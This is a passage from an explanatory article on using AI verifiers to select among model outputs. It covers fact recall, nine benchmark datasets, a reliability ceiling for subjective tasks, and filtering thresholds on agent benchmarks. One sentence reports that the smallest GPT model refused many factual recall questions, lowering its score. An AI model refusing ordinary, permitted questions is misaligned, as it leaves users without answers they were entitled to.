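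The study also tested commercial models on stock-market closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Each model had to state the value and, separately, judge a right value and a wrong one. The last two columns are calculated from the study's figures, with every failure to reject a wrong value counted as an acceptance.

| Model | Stated the value | Accepted the right value | Accepted a wrong value | t/f |
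|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% | 1.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% | 2.3 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 46% | 1.5 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 71% | 0.7 |

In both families, larger models were better at telling right values from wrong ones, which suggests that scale improves fact-checking. The smallest GPT model scored 0% on the recall questions partly because it refused to answer many of them.

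The study did not test best-of-N, and its results don't show that selection would work. The researchers created the wrong values themselves, for example by shifting closing values by up to 2% and changing basketball scores by 1 to 10 points. In self-verification, the wrong values are the model's own mistakes, and whatever caused a mistake may also lead the model to accept it.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of right ones and 12% of wrong ones. If it were equally good at rejecting its own mistakes, selection would raise its accuracy on a typical game from 50% to about 87%. The tiny gains on Natural Questions suggest that models are much worse at rejecting their own mistakes, although those models were older and the check was simple.

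Another test in the study also suggests that realistic errors are harder to reject than random ones. The researchers asked the models whether a given song held a given position in the American singles chart in a given week. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. Similarly, when the researchers changed the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models stopped stating the old answer but continued to accept it along with the new one. Such a verifier could not screen out outdated answers from a generator with older training data.

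Selection also adds few correct answers when a model can recognize a fact but almost never state it, because few of the outputs to select from are correct. With GPT 5.4's rates for basketball scores, selection would raise a solve rate of 1% to only about 6%. The benefit is largest for facts that a model recalls only some of the time. A larger model will have fewer of these among well-known facts and more among obscure ones.

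Models share errors about facts too, which limits how much asking a second model helps. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the same wrong closing values 3.3 times as often as they would have with independent errors. Looking the value up avoids this problem because the check no longer depends on any model's memory.

### Nine datasets compared

For each of nine datasets, Lu and colleagues plotted how accurately models judged solutions against how accurately models solved the problems. The datasets fell into two groups.

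| Easier to verify | Harder to verify |
|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | Matrix multiplication |
| GSM8K (school maths) | CSQA (everyday knowledge) |
| 3SAT (logic puzzles) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
| Sudoku | MMLU, science and technology |
| | MMLU, social sciences |

On the datasets in the left column, models judged solutions more accurately than their solve rates would suggest. The gains were also larger than in the right column, whether a model checked its own solutions, those of its own family or those of other families. Lu and colleagues explain the split much as Song and colleagues do. A Sudoku or 3SAT solution is much quicker to check than to find, whereas checking a science or general-knowledge answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Matrix multiplication is in the right column because, they argue, a verifier has to redo the calculation.

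That last argument isn't quite right. To check whether the product of matrices A and B is C, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers x, multiply B by x, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times x. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, this takes about 30,000 multiplications, compared with a million to compute the product directly, and a few repetitions make it very unlikely that the verifier will miss an error. The models presumably didn't use this trick. How easy a task is to verify therefore depends partly on the verifier's method, and a more capable model might find a better one.

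The format of the questions may also explain part of the split. The four knowledge datasets are normally multiple-choice tests. A model that doesn't know the answer can still pick the right option by luck, and a verifier can't tell a lucky guess from a wrong one by examining the reasoning. A guess is rarely right on the maths problems and puzzles. Nine datasets are too few to separate the effect of format from that of knowledge.

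Across the nine datasets, the gain from self-verification had almost no relation to the solve rate. When models checked other models' solutions, the gain was larger on datasets with higher solve rates. This trend comes from comparing datasets for the same set of models, so it may not show that selection will help more as models improve and every dataset becomes easier. A strong model's errors on an easy dataset may be very different from an average model's. AIME also departed from the trend, possibly because some of the models had seen similar problems in training.

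### Work with no agreed right answer

People may disagree about which essays, business plans or pieces of advice are correct. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) sorts tasks by what is needed to settle the correct answer. In fully verifiable tasks, such as formal proofs, the request alone is enough. In ideally verifiable tasks, the request is not enough, but further information would be, as with factual questions, where someone can look up the answer. In unverifiable tasks, such as creative writing, correctness depends on subjective judgements that no further information can settle.

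Majumdar expresses this as a reliability ceiling:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Here X is the request and Y is the output the user wants. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before seeing the request, and I(X; Y) is the amount of that uncertainty the request removes, both in bits. Suppose a client is equally likely to want any of four reports, so H(Y) is 2 bits. If the request rules out two of them, it removes 1 bit and the ceiling is 0.5. Supplying the client's style guide raises the ceiling to 1 if the guide identifies the right one of the remaining two, but no additional information will raise it if the choice depends on the client's mood that day.

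Majumdar proves that no model, whatever its size, can output more information about Y than the request contains. The proof covers anything computed from the request alone, so it also applies to a generator combined with a verifier given only the request and the candidates. A verifier with more information, such as the style guide or the user's earlier corrections, can do better. For tasks of this kind, giving the verifier more context may therefore improve selection beyond what a larger verifier could achieve.

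The ceiling can understate how much a verifier could help with open-ended tasks. It measures how well the request determines one particular output, but a person who asks for a limerick about a cat might be happy with any of thousands. For code, Majumdar addresses this by treating all programs that behave alike as the same output. For writing, the intended class could similarly include every acceptable limerick, and a verifier could then select outputs that belong to it.

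Majumdar also offers evidence from benchmarks. On most writing benchmarks, the best models have similar scores, well below the maximum. On maths benchmarks where the best models have similar scores, those scores are close to perfect. A ceiling on subjective tasks would produce this pattern, but so would inconsistent grading of writing, or leading models that had learned to write in the same way, so the scores don't show where the ceiling is.

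Measuring whether selection helps with such work requires first deciding what counts as correct. One option is a list of requirements, such as covering certain points, staying under a length limit and matching the source documents. A verifier can check these, and larger models are likely to check them better. But a list almost always omits part of what makes writing good, and selecting harder on the list will favour outputs that meet its requirements but have few other merits.

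An output can also count as good if most readers would prefer it to an unselected one, which is the idea behind the win rate in the previous section. The extent to which readers agree then limits how many of them selection can satisfy, and a larger model can approach that limit but can't change it. If 60% of readers prefer one of two drafts, even a verifier that predicts the majority perfectly will pick the draft that 40% of readers like less.

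A third criterion is whether a particular user would approve the output. This is closest to what the user wants and avoids disagreement between readers, but the verifier needs to know a good deal about the user. The same draft can meet one of these criteria and fail another, so a result obtained with one is weak evidence about the others.

Models may still be able to recognize good writing that they can't produce. *The Future of Facts* cites earlier work in which models preferred a stronger model's outputs to their own. This ability helps with choosing between different models, but it helps less when all the candidate outputs come from one model and are about equally good.

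### Long agent runs

A verifier has more to examine when an agent fixes a bug than when a model writes an essay or answers a trivia question. It can check the change to the program and the record of which commands the agent ran and what happened. In SWE-bench Verified, a change counts as correct if it passes the project's hidden tests.

Iyengar found that, with one attempt per issue, discarding attempts the verifier scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. This implies that the verifier rejected about 23% of the correct changes.

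Stricter filtering helped when there were several attempts. Iyengar used some of the issues to choose a pass mark for each number of attempts, then tested the choices on the rest. The choices were no filter for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The table shows why, using invented acceptance rates and a solve rate of 0.3. The lenient verifier accepts 95% of correct changes and 60% of wrong ones, and the strict verifier accepts 60% of correct changes and 10% of wrong ones.

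| Attempts | No filter | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

With few attempts, the strict verifier often rejects everything. With many, it nearly always accepts something, and what it accepts is usually right.

Iyengar's tests covered 1 to 16 attempts. Always using a pass mark of 0.5 gave results 2.6 percentage points below the best choice on average, and never filtering gave results 3.6 points below it. Choosing the pass mark for each number of attempts, while allowing for the verifier's leniency on easy issues, reduced the gap to 0.3 points. A fixed pass mark can therefore make selection look harmful or helpful depending on how many attempts a study allowed.

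The agent in that experiment was a 32-billion-parameter model. Kwok and colleagues tested stronger agents in July 2026. Their system compared attempts in pairs and returned the one with the best overall score, so it never rejected them all. On Terminal-Bench, it chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Verified, it chose among three attempts, one each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. On MedAgentBench, which simulates work with patients' electronic records, it chose among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

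| Benchmark | Single attempt | After selection | Coverage | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, version 2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 3.4 | 0.20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| MedAgentBench | 70.2% | 73.3% | – | 3.1 | 0.10 |

All three gains are small. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the gain there is three more tasks solved. On SWE-bench Verified, the single-attempt figure is an average over three models. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, resolved 76.8% of issues, so running all three and selecting among their outputs added 1.4 points over using that model alone.

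Selection achieved 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. The verifier on both benchmarks was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model than the generators, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. If weaker models could not detect strong generators' errors, selection would have added nothing.

One Terminal-Bench task shows what a verifier can find in the record of a run. The agent had to rewrite a slow database query so that it ran faster and returned the same results. Two attempts produced a faster query. In the successful one, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its results with the new query's. In the failed one, it created a new database and never compared results on the real one. A reader who saw only the two queries might not have noticed any difference.

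Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the missing comparison but described it as a minor weakness. When it scored the two attempts in whole numbers from 1 to 5, they tied in 88 of 100 trials. When the score was instead an average on a 20-point scale, weighted by the probability the model gave each score, the successful attempt scored higher in 77 of 100 trials.

Dividing correctness into parts also helped. Kwok and colleagues had the verifier judge separately whether a run met all the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the record showed no signs of failure. Each criterion alone ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 75% to 76% of the time, and the three together did so 78% of the time. Each criterion covers a part of correctness that the others can miss.

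The same approach worked on videos of robots. The verifier had to pick which of two attempts at the same instruction made more progress. It agreed with the reference ranking on 87.4% of 500 pairs, compared with 70.8% when the same model gave whole-number scores and 81.4% for a reward model trained on robot data. Progress is a matter of degree, but people can see it and largely agree on it, so it is easier to judge than the quality of an essay.

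Long runs also contain misleading evidence. When Kwok and colleagues scored Terminal-Bench runs step by step, the scores rose almost as steadily in failed runs as in successful ones (the average rank correlation between score and step number was 0.77 for failed runs and 0.85 for successful ones). An agent that is going to fail can appear to make progress for nearly the whole run, so a verifier that stops unpromising runs early would have much less evidence to use than one that waits for the end.
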